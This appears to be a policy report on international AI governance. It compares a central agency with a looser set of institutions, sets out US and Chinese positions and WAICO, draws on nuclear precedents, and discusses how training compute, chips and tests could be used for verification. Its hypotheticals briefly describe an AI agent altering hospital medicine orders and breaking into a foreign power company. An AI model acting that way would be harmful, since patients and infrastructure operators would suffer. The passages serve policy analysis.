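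The developer might also warn the governments that signed the Paris Call. According to the longer Dutch list, five of the ten signed it: Britain, Canada, France, Japan and Sierra Leone. Kenya could learn of the incident through the network of safety institutes. Brazil, Bangladesh and Zambia, which belong to neither group, would depend on the news, a friendly government or informal contacts between national cyber-security teams.

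Each country would then investigate its own hospitals. The developer and the shipping company would hold the most useful evidence, the record of what the agent did and why. American authorities could use legal powers to demand the developer's records, and the EU has some powers over companies that sell there, but Zambia could do little more than request them. The safety institutes might try to reproduce the agent's behaviour and compare results. UNESCO and the OECD have no investigators to send.

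The developer could act fastest by cutting off the shipping company's access to the model. Any of the ten governments could tell its hospitals to disconnect the ordering software. The EU could fine the developer if it had broken European law, and the United States could use its powers under American law. A small country could ban the model, but the developer might barely notice the lost sales.

Now suppose developers had to report to a single agency with the right to investigate. The developer would send one report, and the agency's duty officer could warn all ten governments the same day. One team could compare the hospitals' records with the agent's and publish a single account of the cause, so Bangladesh would get the same account as Britain.

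This would work only if the United States had joined, because the agency's right to see the developer's records would come from the developer's home country. Under the Stimson plan, the agency's staff could then publish a finding and advise governments, while Christoph's organisation could order a shutdown. With only one agency, all ten countries might also wait if its staff misjudged the report or a powerful member delayed the warning, whereas under a divided system British officials can warn Canada without asking anyone's permission.

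In this example, an agency would help most with warnings and access to records. Governments could provide the warnings more cheaply through a shared incident desk, hosted by an existing organisation, that took reports from any developer or government and alerted every country affected. Access to records would be harder to arrange, since it would need either a treaty or a law in the developer's home country.

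### Overlap, gaps and the choice of forum

The Carnegie paper concedes that with nobody in charge, institutions may contradict one another, repeat each other's work or leave some problems unaddressed. Duplication is already visible. The signatories of the leaders' call asked for common standards in September 2026, those of the Paris Call promised a common evaluation framework in November, and Britain is preparing standards for the G20. Norway, Finland, Canada and the Netherlands signed both calls, so their officials may soon be negotiating similar texts in several places. Norway probably has enough officials for this, but a government with two AI specialists cannot cover every meeting.

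Some duplication is useful. Two institutes that test a model separately may catch each other's mistakes, and if one government closes its institute, others can carry on the work.

Gaps are more worrying. Governments excluded military AI from the UN Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue, and in the hospital example, none of the five bodies in the table above can make a developer hand over its records. Supporters of a regime complex can reply that governments can add a body wherever they find a gap. But governments may not find the gap until after an accident, and the country best placed to fill it may not want to.

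A government that dislikes one institution's rules can also turn to another or found a rival, which political scientists call "forum shopping". The Carnegie paper treats cyberspace as a warning, because discord among the major powers has left its governance extremely fragmented. AI governance could fragment too, with China backing its own organisation while the United States resists global governance through the UN.

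Companies might have a similar choice. Under the Paris Call, developers promise to follow safety standards that competent national authorities have "established or recognized". A developer under a lenient authority could keep that promise while doing much less than a competitor under a stricter one.

The Carnegie paper recommends that governments agree on shared principles early and keep rivals involved where they can, as Britain did by inviting China to its 2023 AI Safety Summit. A single agency would not end forum shopping, because a government that disliked the agency's rules could refuse to join.

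### Who takes part

Smaller groups can move faster partly because they leave most countries out. In 2024, the High-level Advisory Body found that 118 countries had joined none of seven leading initiatives, and newer groups have not changed this pattern much.

| Group or text | Countries taking part | United States | China | African participation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD | 38 | Yes | No | None |
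| Network of safety institutes (founders, 2024) | 9, and the EU | Yes | No | Kenya |
| Paris summit statement (February 2025) | 58 | No | Yes | Includes the African Union Commission |
| Paris Call (November 2026) | 6 or 9, depending on the list | No | No | Sierra Leone, on the longer list |
| G20 | 19, the EU and the African Union | Yes | Yes | South Africa and the African Union |

The 2025 statement, which is separate from the Paris Call, shows the risk of seeking wide support for general principles. The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) reports that 58 countries, including China and India, backed the statement's call for open, inclusive and ethical AI. Britain refused to sign because the text lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not address national security, according to ITPro's *UK and US reject Paris AI summit agreement*. The United States, home to the leading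 AI companies, also refused to sign. Its vice president, JD Vance, warned at the summit that too much regulation could hold the industry back.

Of the groups in the table, only the G20 includes both the United States and China. It also gives Africa a collective seat, but most poorer countries would have to rely on others to represent them.

Defenders of coalitions reply that a group can start small and grow. The Paris Call remained open to new signatories, and Burnham has offered other countries the help of Britain's AI Security Institute. Yet a country that joins late usually has to accept rules that others wrote. To address this, Nabil proposes that the UN, where nearly every country already has a seat, provide advice and impartial risk assessments to governments that lack their own experts.

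A coalition could also share some benefits with countries outside it. Test results in a public repository would be as useful to a regulator in Dhaka as to one in Paris. And if hospitals in Zambia are ordering the wrong drugs, someone should warn the country whether or not it has signed a declaration.

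## The case against central control, and US and Chinese policy

Neither the United States nor China signed the leaders' call of September 2026, although an agency would need both countries' permission to inspect most of the leading laboratories. The American government rejects central control of AI outright. China supports a role for the UN and has also founded its own organisation in Shanghai.

### Local rules and national sovereignty

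*Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (Kratsios, 2026) gives the fullest account of the American objection. Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued in New Delhi in February that AI governance has to be local because it should serve the needs of particular people. He believes international efforts offer a country either an empty symbol or a loss of self-determination.

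For example, a country with few radiologists may reasonably accept software that misses more tumours than a specialist would, because many of its patients now have nobody to read their scans. A richer country may refuse the same software, so a single worldwide standard would be wrong for at least one of them.

Most advocates of an agency would accept this argument for everyday uses of AI. OpenAI's founders, for example, wanted each country to decide for itself what an AI may say. The argument is much weaker for a model that could help someone make a virus, because the victims may live in a country whose rules never applied to the developer.

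The US mission to the UN holds that no international body can impose central mandates that constrain AI, according to Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament campaign group. But treaty organisations normally have authority only over states that agree to it. IAEA inspections rest on consent, and a government can also leave an international body, as the United States left the IPCC. If the United States joined an AI agency, the agency would have only the powers that American negotiators had accepted.

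Some designs do put pressure on countries that never agreed. Under the plan by Trager and colleagues, members would close their markets to AI from countries that failed certification. In Christoph's organisation, a two-thirds vote could decide important questions over the objections of other members. The sovereignty objection applies fully to these two plans, but much less to an agency that works by consent.

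It also matters less to small countries, which have little control over frontier AI to lose.

### The price of caution

Kratsios said people abandoned nuclear power, which he described as the foundation for a future of abundance, and he fears they will do the same with AI. He argued that a focus on "speculative risks" weakens competition and cuts developing countries off from the AI economy.

An agency would probably be too cautious, because its staff would be blamed for approving a model that caused a disaster but not for delaying a useful one. If they delayed a medical model by a year, for example, nobody could name the patients it would have saved.

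The nuclear comparison is less convincing. High construction costs and the accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986 did much to turn governments and voters against nuclear power, while the IAEA has promoted it since 1957. Better safety rules might have kept more reactors open by preventing the accidents. Guterres made roughly this point in his November remarks on public trust in nuclear energy.

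Kratsios and Guterres are closer on this point than Kratsios's language suggests. Kratsios named a lack of trust as one of two main limits on the use of AI in the United States, and said that earning trust requires policies that protect the public. He would have national legislators write those policies for particular sectors and uses. The dispute is therefore over whether any rules should apply to the general-purpose model itself, and whether foreigners should check compliance.

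### Capture by rivals and by large firms

American officials also worry about who would run an agency. In February 2026 Lauren Lovelace, a counsellor at the US mission, told the General Assembly that the United States would not "cede authority over AI" to international bodies that authoritarian governments might influence. She said such governments want to spread their vision of "controlled surveillance societies", according to an Associated Press report in Newsday.

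At the same meeting, Ukraine objected to a Russian member of the UN Scientific Panel, Andrei Neznamov, because of his links to Russian institutions, including a large state-owned bank. One member among 40 can do little to distort a scientific report, but an inspector can do more harm alone, because a single visit to a laboratory may be enough to learn a valuable secret. Governments can refuse to admit individual IAEA inspectors, and they would need at least that protection with an AI agency.

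James Lewis, of the Center for European Policy Analysis, expects resistance even without hostile governments. He told CyberScoop, in *UN seeks to build consensus on 'safe, secure and trustworthy' AI*, that countries that invest most in AI may reject advice from experts whose own countries use it less. He compared those experts to passengers "telling you how to drive the bus". But they still have a right to ask whether AI is being handled responsibly, and Lewis himself thinks the AI industry is "completely incapable of judging risk".

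Large companies could capture an agency less visibly. Kratsios argued that safety policy "entrenches incumbents", and fixed compliance costs support his argument because they take a larger share of a small company's revenue. If every developer had to pay $5 million a year for audits, a company with annual revenue of $10 billion would spend 0.05% of it on them, while a start-up with revenue of $20 million would spend 25%. The large company could afford even stricter rules, so it could ask for them, and it would gain if its small competitors closed as a result.

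Governments can reduce this danger by exempting small developers, as OpenAI's founders suggested in 2023. But someone has to set the exemption threshold and keep updating it, and most of the engineers who understand it best work for the companies it would regulate. Large firms also influence national regulators, so refusing to create an international agency would not solve the problem.

### Grossi's objection

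Many advocates want to copy the IAEA, but its director general, Rafael Grossi, is sceptical. In an interview with the Russian state news agency РИА Новости, published on 7 July as *Гросси выступил против глобального контроля над искусственным интеллектом* (2026), he said that he was no great supporter of what some people call AI governance. He thinks the world of algorithms is so complex that it is almost impossible to take in what is happening in Russia, China and the United States. He asked how anyone could lump all of it together and pretend to govern it.

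Grossi's proposal is more moderate than the headline, which has him opposing global control of AI. He wants a practical approach with some common criteria. He also wants to work with the leading AI companies to obtain certain minimum guarantees, as the IAEA does with Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company. An agency that did only this would do a good part of what the Stimson Center asked for in 2023.

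His argument from complexity is also weaker than it seems. IAEA inspectors track particular materials at particular sites, not everything a country does with physics. An AI agency could likewise ignore most software and monitor a few developers of the most capable models. It would still have trouble with models that anyone can copy, because a company's guarantees do not bind the people who download them.

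Grossi is a candidate to succeed Guterres, who leaves office at the end of 2026, so his opinion may soon matter more. AFP's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (16 September 2026) is about another candidate, Ivonne A-Baki, a diplomat from Ecuador and Lebanon whom Tonga nominated, so it is not evidence that Grossi has changed his mind.

A-Baki warned that a third world war would involve AI as well as nuclear weapons, according to Lrytas' *Kandidatė į JT vadoves* (2026), a Lithuanian version of the AFP report. She wants the United States and China to cooperate instead of competing, and to agree on the technology's future. She is a former ambassador in Washington and calls herself a very good friend of President Trump. Her plan depends on the two powers agreeing, whereas Grossi would start with the companies. A Secretary-General could encourage either approach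 but has no authority to order it.

### What the American government has said and done

At a Security Council debate on AI in September 2025, the US representative said, "We totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control". According to the UN's meeting summary, *'Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It', Cautions Secretary-General*, he added that excessive regulation encourages centralisation and raises the danger that people will use AI "for tyranny and conquest". He listed "so-called 'existential risks'" among the ideological fixations that he said endanger progress.

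The Lexington Institute's *Kratsios On AI* identifies the speaker as Kratsios. The institute, an American think tank, praised him for telling the UN that it would not dictate American AI policy.

In February 2026, the United States asked for a recorded vote on the appointment of the 40 members of the UN Scientific Panel. The General Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2. Paraguay joined the United States in voting against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 member states recorded no vote. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did China and Russia.

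The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* reports that the American representative called both the panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She urged the UN to concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and not to try to regulate or stifle technologies that she said would decide economic and strategic competition in this century.

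This is a strange objection to a panel that cannot regulate anything. Its experts summarise research, and two of them, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, are American. Lovelace also complained that the selection was not transparent. The United States could have asked for better procedures, as Britain did when it voted for the panel and urged the members to publish their rules for using evidence and handling disagreements. Instead, it voted against the panel. Since it opposed a body that only writes reports, it is unlikely to welcome international inspectors.

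The same attitude extends beyond AI. According to the United Nations summary of a 2026 Security Council meeting, Michael DeSombre, an assistant secretary of state, said that American foreign policy was "no longer beholden" to a network of international institutions.

As an alternative for other governments, Kratsios announced in New Delhi new support for the American AI Exports Program, through which countries buy chips, data centres and models from American companies. Several US agencies and a new World Bank fund would help developing countries pay. Volunteers in a new branch of the Peace Corps would help them use AI in public services, and a National Champions Initiative would bring local companies into the program. He called this "real AI sovereignty", because the equipment and data would stay within the buyer's borders.

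For a health ministry with no computing power of its own, this may be more useful than a seat at a UN meeting. But buying an American model gives a country no say in how the developer tests it. Kratsios also said, as proof of success, that more than three-quarters of the billion people who use the leading American AI platforms live outside the United States. Most of the people whom a faulty American model could harm therefore have no vote in American elections.

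The American government's hostility to UN bodies has not stopped it from talking to China, its main rival, about AI. President Trump was playing down AI's risks in September 2026, and the Otago Daily Times' *UN chief sounds alarm on AI risk after Trump plays it down* contrasts his view with Guterres's. But his government's dialogue with China on AI became public that same month, and the two governments discussed guardrails in November.

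### China's policy and its new organisation

Chinese officials speak much more warmly of global AI governance. At the Security Council debate of September 2025, Ma Zhaoxu, a senior foreign ministry official, called for an international consensus on it. China then voted for the UN Scientific Panel's members, two of whom are Chinese, and asked the panel to treat capacity-building (giving countries the skills and equipment to use AI) as a "core issue".

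China's main institutional project lies outside the UN. Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, as China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025) reported. The proposal became the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which President Xi Jinping said answered the call of the Global South, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

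Under the agreement, WAICO is an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial* (2026) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Its aims are to promote cooperation and global governance, and to make AI beneficial, safe and fair. The ministry's summary mentions no inspections and no duties for companies. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), an announcement from the RCC, a group of communications authorities in former Soviet states, also lists wider access to AI technologies and services as an objective.

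Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica also signed at the end of July, according to 央视新闻's *又有多国签署《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026), a report by China's state broadcaster. These eight countries were among the nine members that WAICO gained between its founding and November.

WAICO's members have practical reasons to join. Ethiopia's technology ministry described membership as part of the country's commitment to digital transformation and technology cooperation, according to Xinhua's *Ethiopia commits to enhanced global AI cooperation with WAICO membership* (2026). Most African governments had no part in the earlier initiatives that the High-level Advisory Body counted, but they can join WAICO from the start.

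A signature usually does not bind a state until its own authorities approve the treaty, as China's legislature did in early November. The Xinhua report *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (曹 and 孙, 2026) quotes the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun inviting more countries to join WAICO. The organization has a treaty, a headquarters city and a list of members, but its staff have yet to show what they can do.

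*人工智能全球治理重在行动* (2026), a commentary in China's Economic Daily (经济日报), justifies WAICO on the grounds that AI governance is badly fragmented and that developing countries have too little part in it. WAICO may well give those countries a larger part, but it is less clear that another organisation will reduce fragmentation, particularly one the United States has not joined. Guterres, at least, does not treat it as a competitor. He attended the signing and called WAICO a "natural development" of an initiative Xi launched in 2023.

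WAICO covers much of the development work that the Stimson Center wanted from its agency. Its members could in theory add inspections later. The American objection about capture would then be at its strongest, since American companies would be very unlikely to open their laboratories to an organisation headquartered in Shanghai. The Chinese government would also have to let foreigners inspect Chinese developers, and nothing in its public statements suggests it is ready to do that.

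Chinese officials mostly talk about access and representation. A government can support global governance in that sense without accepting any limit on its own laboratories. This may explain why Stanciuc found China missing from the leaders' call, which sought mandatory testing and verification.

### What the two governments have accepted together

The two countries' records differ sharply on most international texts and bodies.

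| Text or body | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | Refused to sign | Signed |
| Members of the UN Scientific Panel, February 2026 | Voted against | Voted in favour |
| WAICO, July 2026 | Not a member | Founder and host |
| Leaders' call, September 2026 | Did not sign | Did not sign |
| Bilateral dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | Accepted | Accepted |

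The incident channel in the last row may turn out to be the most important item. It gives officials in each country someone to call when an AI system does something dangerous across the border. Suppose an agent built on an American model breaks into a Chinese power company. Chinese officials might mistake the intrusion for an attack by the US government and respond in kind. A channel would let American officials explain what had happened, if the developer had told them.

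The American and Soviet governments set up a hotline in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis, for much the same reason. It made misunderstandings less likely, but it did not verify anything or limit weapons, and it served only those two governments. A US-China channel would not have helped Australia in June 2026, or the Zambian hospitals in the example of the altered medicine orders.

The November talks on guardrails are harder to assess because officials' statements after a meeting are weak evidence of an agreement. Each side can describe the conversation to suit its own public, and neither can later hold the other to unwritten terms. Written terms would have to define an incident, name the officials who must report it and set a deadline. They would also have to state which systems a guardrail covers and what a developer must not do with them. Until the two governments publish such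 terms, the dialogue is best understood as a place where they might negotiate rules, and other countries cannot rely on it for protection.

### Whether rivals can found an agency

Governments have tried before to put a dangerous technology under an international authority while two great powers competed over it, and the first attempt failed. In June 1946, when only the United States had nuclear weapons, its representative Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission. Under the plan, an international authority would own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity in the world, from uranium mining onwards, and its inspectors could go anywhere. Countries that broke the rules would be punished, and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto the punishment. Once the system worked, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had.

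Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet representative, replied five days later by proposing the opposite order, in which countries would ban and destroy nuclear weapons before negotiating controls. His government also refused to give up its veto. In December, ten of the commission's 12 members voted for the American plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan could not go ahead without Soviet consent, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

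Each government wanted the other to take the first risk. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory and give up its own research while the United States still had its bombs, whereas Gromyko's would have had the United States destroy its bombs in return for a promise. Better drafting might not have solved this, because Stalin's bomb programme was already under way and the American government did not want to give up its lead on trust.

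A plan for AI could fail in the same way. If the leading country insisted on inspections before it slowed down, its rival would suspect it of trying to freeze the race while it was ahead. The leader, in turn, would suspect that a rival asking for a pause before any inspections meant to use the time to catch up. The veto is also still a problem, because Christoph's organisation would rely on the Security Council to deal with a defiant state. Removing the veto would repeat the demand that the Soviet Union refused in 1946.

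The second attempt had a smaller aim and succeeded. The United States and the Soviet Union both helped negotiate the IAEA's Statute and joined the agency when it opened in 1957. By then each had nuclear weapons, and the agency had no authority over either arsenal. Soviet officials were suspicious of nuclear safeguards at first but came to support them in the 1960s, as both governments grew more worried about other countries getting the bomb. In January 1968 the two submitted identical drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which required countries without nuclear weapons, but not those that already had them, to accept IAEA inspections. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, the two governments worked with other exporters to restrict the sale of nuclear technology.

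The IAEA shows that great powers can found an agency during a cold war and keep cooperating through serious quarrels, but the inspections they agreed to were mostly of other countries. In frontier AI, the American and Chinese laboratories most need inspection. An agency modelled on the IAEA might stop dangerous models from spreading to terrorists and third countries, a worthwhile aim that both governments could share, but it would do nothing about the race between them.

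Getting other countries to accept it would also be hard. At the Security Council in September 2025, Sierra Leone's foreign minister asked for a global framework to limit the harm a few countries and companies can do with so much power. Developing countries would be right to object to a treaty that restricted them and exempted those few countries and companies.

Under the 1987 missile treaty, American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's bases. Their job was easier in one respect than an AI inspector's would be, because they knew which missiles to look for and could count them. Their governments had also been negotiating over arms for two decades by then. The first US-China talks on AI incidents resemble the US-Soviet hotline of 1963 much more than the 1987 treaty.

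### An agency without one or both

Supporters could still found an agency and hope that the United States and China would join later. Until then, how much the agency could do would depend on which countries stayed out.

| Members | What the agency could examine | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Both powers | Unreleased models in both countries, if the treaty allows it | Either could obstruct or leave |
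| The United States without China | American laboratories, and Chinese models that are on sale or free to download | American companies would complain that only they face limits |
| China without the United States | Chinese laboratories, and American models on sale | No view of unreleased American models |
| Neither | Models on sale or free to download, and the members' own developers | No view of the most advanced work before release |

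The second and third cases are unstable. A government that opened its laboratories while its rival's stayed closed would put itself at a disadvantage in a race it believes it must win. It might do so for a limited time to show good faith, or if the rules were mild enough to place little burden on its companies. Otherwise it would probably wait for the other to join, and the agency would start without either government.

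Such an agency could test any model that the public can buy, and study downloadable models more closely, even if the developer's government objected. It could collect reports of incidents in member countries and warn the others. It could also advise a ministry before it signs a contract with a foreign supplier, when a small country has the most influence over the terms.

The members could gain further access through their markets. American companies have hundreds of millions of users abroad, and members could require independent test results before a model goes on sale in their countries. Three leading American developers signed the Paris Call without their government, so some might cooperate. But a company could withhold its best model from countries that asked too much, and the US government might treat the requirement as a trade barrier and retaliate. A large bloc that included the European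 Union could withstand that pressure better than a group of small states.

The 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty offers a precedent for a monitoring body that works without full support from the great powers. The treaty has never come into force, partly because the United States and China have signed but not ratified it. The organisation preparing for the treaty has nevertheless built a worldwide network of sensors, which detected all six of North Korea's declared nuclear tests. The organisation cannot carry out on-site inspections until the treaty comes into force.

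An AI agency without the two powers would be in a worse position, because a training run, unlike an underground explosion, causes no tremors that other countries can detect. The agency would learn about most of the dangerous models only when their developers released them or when something went wrong.

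## Whether an agency could check compliance

Even if the United States and China both admitted inspectors, the inspectors would need something to count, as nuclear inspectors count uranium and plutonium. A 2023 Stimson Center paper acknowledged that AI has no equally clear physical marker. Most researchers looking for a substitute have since settled on computing power, because training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, which are harder to copy than software.

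### How nuclear safeguards work

A country that joins the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons must sign a safeguards agreement with the IAEA. It declares all its nuclear material and the facilities that hold it, then keeps accounts and reports what arrives, what leaves and what it uses up.

Inspectors visit the facilities and compare the accounts with the material. They count fuel assemblies, weigh containers and take samples for analysis. The material a plant held at the start of the year, plus what arrived and minus what left, should equal what it holds at the end. For example, a plant that starts with 200 kilograms of plutonium, receives 50 and ships 40 should have 210. If the inspectors find 209.9, the difference is probably measurement error or residue in the pipes. If they find 200, the operator has to explain the missing 10 kilograms.

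Between inspectors' visits, seals show whether anyone has opened a container, and cameras record movements in storage areas. This lets a small staff monitor many sites, because inspectors don't have to remeasure the contents of a container if its seal is unbroken.

If the figures don't match, the staff first ask the country to explain. If they cannot resolve the matter, the director general takes it to the Board of Governors, which can declare the country in breach of its agreement and report it to the Security Council.

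The IAEA has also decided how much missing material matters. A "significant quantity" is roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in manufacture. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* reproduces the current values:

| Material | Significant quantity |
|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg |
| Uranium-233 | 8 kg |
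| Highly enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 |
| Less enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 |

The inspectors also aim to detect a loss within a set time. An older glossary on the website of the NRC, the American nuclear regulator, gives the goals as one month for material that could go into a weapon and has not been in a reactor, three months for such material once it has been in a reactor, and a year for material that would need more processing first.

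This system missed a large secret programme to enrich uranium in Iraq. Iraq had joined the treaty, and the IAEA regularly found its declared material in order. Inspectors discovered the programme after the 1991 Gulf War, some of it at Tuwaitha, a site they had been visiting for years. They had checked what Iraq declared and had little authority to look anywhere else. In 1997 the IAEA's Board approved a model for an additional agreement, under which countries report more of their nuclear activities and inspectors can visit undeclared places and test for traces of nuclear material.

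An AI agency would have to check what countries declare and look for what they leave out. It would also need fuller access to the United States and China than the IAEA has. Both are among the five nuclear-weapon states in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the IAEA's conclusions about those states for 2024 covered only selected facilities, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*.

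### Five possible substitutes for uranium

The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) argues for counting computing power. The board advises the Secretary-General and is separate from the UN Scientific Panel. It points out that frontier AI requires large amounts of computing power, that the equipment is visible and measurable, and that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. The board also considered inspecting the models themselves, but concluded that present techniques cannot reliably prove to an outsider what happens inside them.

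An agency could ask manufacturers how many chips they sold and to whom, then check that the buyers still have them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built on existing export controls. The agreement would have to list the types of chip it covers. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a study of ways to enforce such agreements, deals only with specialised AI chips and leaves the processors in ordinary computers to later research.

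The location of AI chips is becoming easier to check. Nvidia, the largest maker of these chips, is introducing location checks for companies outside the United States that rent out computing power. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that Nvidia has given no start date, and that researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology say the checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is usually enough to identify the country a chip is in, but not the building. An agency could not tell from sales records or location what a chip is computing.

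**Data centres.** Satellite images can show a large data centre's buildings, cooling equipment and power lines. Its electricity use roughly indicates how much computing it does, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cautions that power use alone cannot distinguish AI training from other work such as climate simulation or financial modelling.

The operators know much more, because they already record which chips a customer uses, for how long, and how much data moves between them, for billing and maintenance. In one test, software that analysed such records recognised AI training with 95% accuracy, across ten kinds of model. Even with that accuracy, most of the jobs it flags will be false alarms if training is rare. If 20 of 1,000 computing jobs are AI training, and the software classifies 95% of each kind correctly, it will flag 19 of the 20 but also 49 of the other 980. Somebody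 would have to check all 68, though nearly three-quarters of them would not be training.

**Training compute.** The total number of operations used to train a model is the closest measure AI has to a weight in kilograms. Inspectors can estimate it from the number of chips, their speed and the length of the training run, but they need the operator's records for a good estimate. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a system in which a developer would notify its government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the company supplying the chips would confirm the notice before granting access to them. Inspectors would learn how large the run was, but not whether the resulting model was safe or worked well.

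A model's weights are the numbers it learns during training, and anyone who has the file containing them can run the model. Unlike uranium, the file can be copied, and it gives off nothing that a sensor could detect. If a developer cooperates, inspectors can compute a short digital fingerprint of the file and later confirm that the model in use is the one they tested. But they cannot tell just by reading the weights whether the model can help design a virus.

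Tests of AI models come closest to measuring what governments worry about. But the agency would depend on the developer for access to an unreleased model or for its test results, and a good result may not hold outside the test.

Inspectors can count chips and data centres fairly reliably, but those counts are a poor guide to how dangerous an AI system is. Tests are a better guide but require the developer's help. An agency would therefore probably use computing power to decide which developers to examine, and tests to decide whether their systems were dangerous.

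### 29,000 chips for 100 days

Laws already use training compute in this way. California's 2025 law on frontier AI applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a one followed by 26 zeros. The equipment behind that number depends on how fast the chips are. Take a chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in real use, which is less than the maximum speed that its maker advertises:

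- In a day of 86,400 seconds, the chip performs about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ operations.
- 10²⁶ operations therefore take about 2.9 million chip-days.
- A developer who wants to finish in 100 days needs about 29,000 chips.

If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, the installation uses about 40 megawatts, roughly as much as 30,000 American homes. An electricity company would notice a new customer of that size.

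If researchers found a training method ten times as efficient, a developer could produce an equally capable model with 10²⁵ operations. Training would take 290,000 chip-days, or 2,900 chips for 100 days, and about four megawatts, which plenty of ordinary data centres use. A rule that begins at 10²⁶ operations would not apply to the model.

If a new chip is ten times as fast and the method stays the same, the developer again needs only 2,900 chips, but the run still takes 10²⁶ operations, so the rule still applies. A rule that counted chips or electricity would miss this run. A threshold in operations is therefore better, although it does not address better methods.

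In Senate testimony that the Stimson paper cites, Dario Amodei estimated that the efficiency of training methods roughly doubles every year. At that rate, a tenfold gain takes about three years and four months. Negotiating a treaty and having national parliaments approve it could easily take as long, so the threshold might be out of date before inspectors used it. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) also warns that rules tied to training compute may quickly become outdated.

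An agency could lower the threshold as methods improve. At 10²⁵ operations, the level at which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, it would have more developers to watch. The *If Anyone Builds It* draft treaty, from supporters of a halt to superintelligence, goes much further. Its Article IV would require countries to report every training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations before it began, hand over all the training code and give the treaty's agency supervised access to the data. On the chips in this example, a run of 10²⁴ operations would take 290 chips 100 days, and a run of 10²² would take three chips the same time. Many university departments could manage the smaller run, and the same inspectors would receive their reports and those of the largest companies.

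More efficient training also leaves less time for an inspection. If inspectors checked monthly, as the IAEA does for its most sensitive material, they would see a 100-day run about three times. After a tenfold gain in efficiency, the developer's original 29,000 chips could train an equally capable model in ten days, between one check and the next. Daley (2026) observes in *Proving the Negative*, an article on the lessons of arms control, that a system which discovers a forbidden run only after someone has trained and copied the model "provides information, not a warning". An AI agency would need to monitor the largest sites continuously, or at least receive notice before each run.

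Developers can also improve a model after training by letting it compute for longer before it answers, which may allow it to solve problems it could not solve before. Daley still considers training compute reasonable to monitor in the near term, because a large run needs so many chips and so much power that it leaves evidence before the model is complete. He treats it as a warning sign, one that governments will have to replace as the technology changes.

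### How ready the methods are

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper with American and Chinese contributors, divides verification into oversight, proof and infrastructure. Oversight includes audits and whistleblower protection. Proof includes cryptographic records that a developer cannot change undetected, and infrastructure includes equipment built into chips or data centres. The methods are at very different stages of development.

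| Method | How it works | Readiness | What it could expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audits and site visits | People compare records, staff accounts and equipment with the rules | Usable now, with the host's consent | Training methods, product plans, anything else inspectors happen to see |
| Reports through computing providers | The developer announces a large run and the provider confirms it | Technically feasible now | Who is training a model, when and on what scale |
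| Confidential testing | Software that both sides have reviewed runs a private test on a private model | Possible in part on recent chips, but not secure against every state | The result, and more if the protection fails |
| Added meters and network monitors | Instruments in existing data centres record power use and traffic | Needs development | The capacity of a site and the pace of its work |
| Verification built into new chips | The chip itself certifies what it has computed | Needs years of development and may not work | Very little, if the design succeeds |

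The UN Scientific Advisory Board found that experts disagreed about when the equipment built into chips might be ready for use between rival states. The most optimistic thought it would take two years and tens of millions of dollars to produce it at scale, while the most pessimistic considered it impossible. Even if the optimists are right, the new chips would need a few more years to make up a large enough share of the world's computing power, so no government should yet sign a treaty that depends on them.

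But an agency might not have to wait for better technology. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) acknowledges that many of the ideal technical methods are not yet feasible, but argues that greater access, such as physical inspection of data centres, can often replace them. Verification could therefore begin with physical inspections and rely more on instruments later. Much of the difficulty would then be diplomatic rather than technical, because the early inspections would be the most intrusive and governments would have had the least time to learn to trust the inspectors.

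*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, is also fairly hopeful, although it starts from pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics. It concludes that governments could check compliance with many agreements without speculative advances, and with some of these using existing hardware. Other agreements would need major investment in new equipment. It estimates that verifying rules on AI in data centres could be possible within a few years if governments made a serious effort, but few have begun one.

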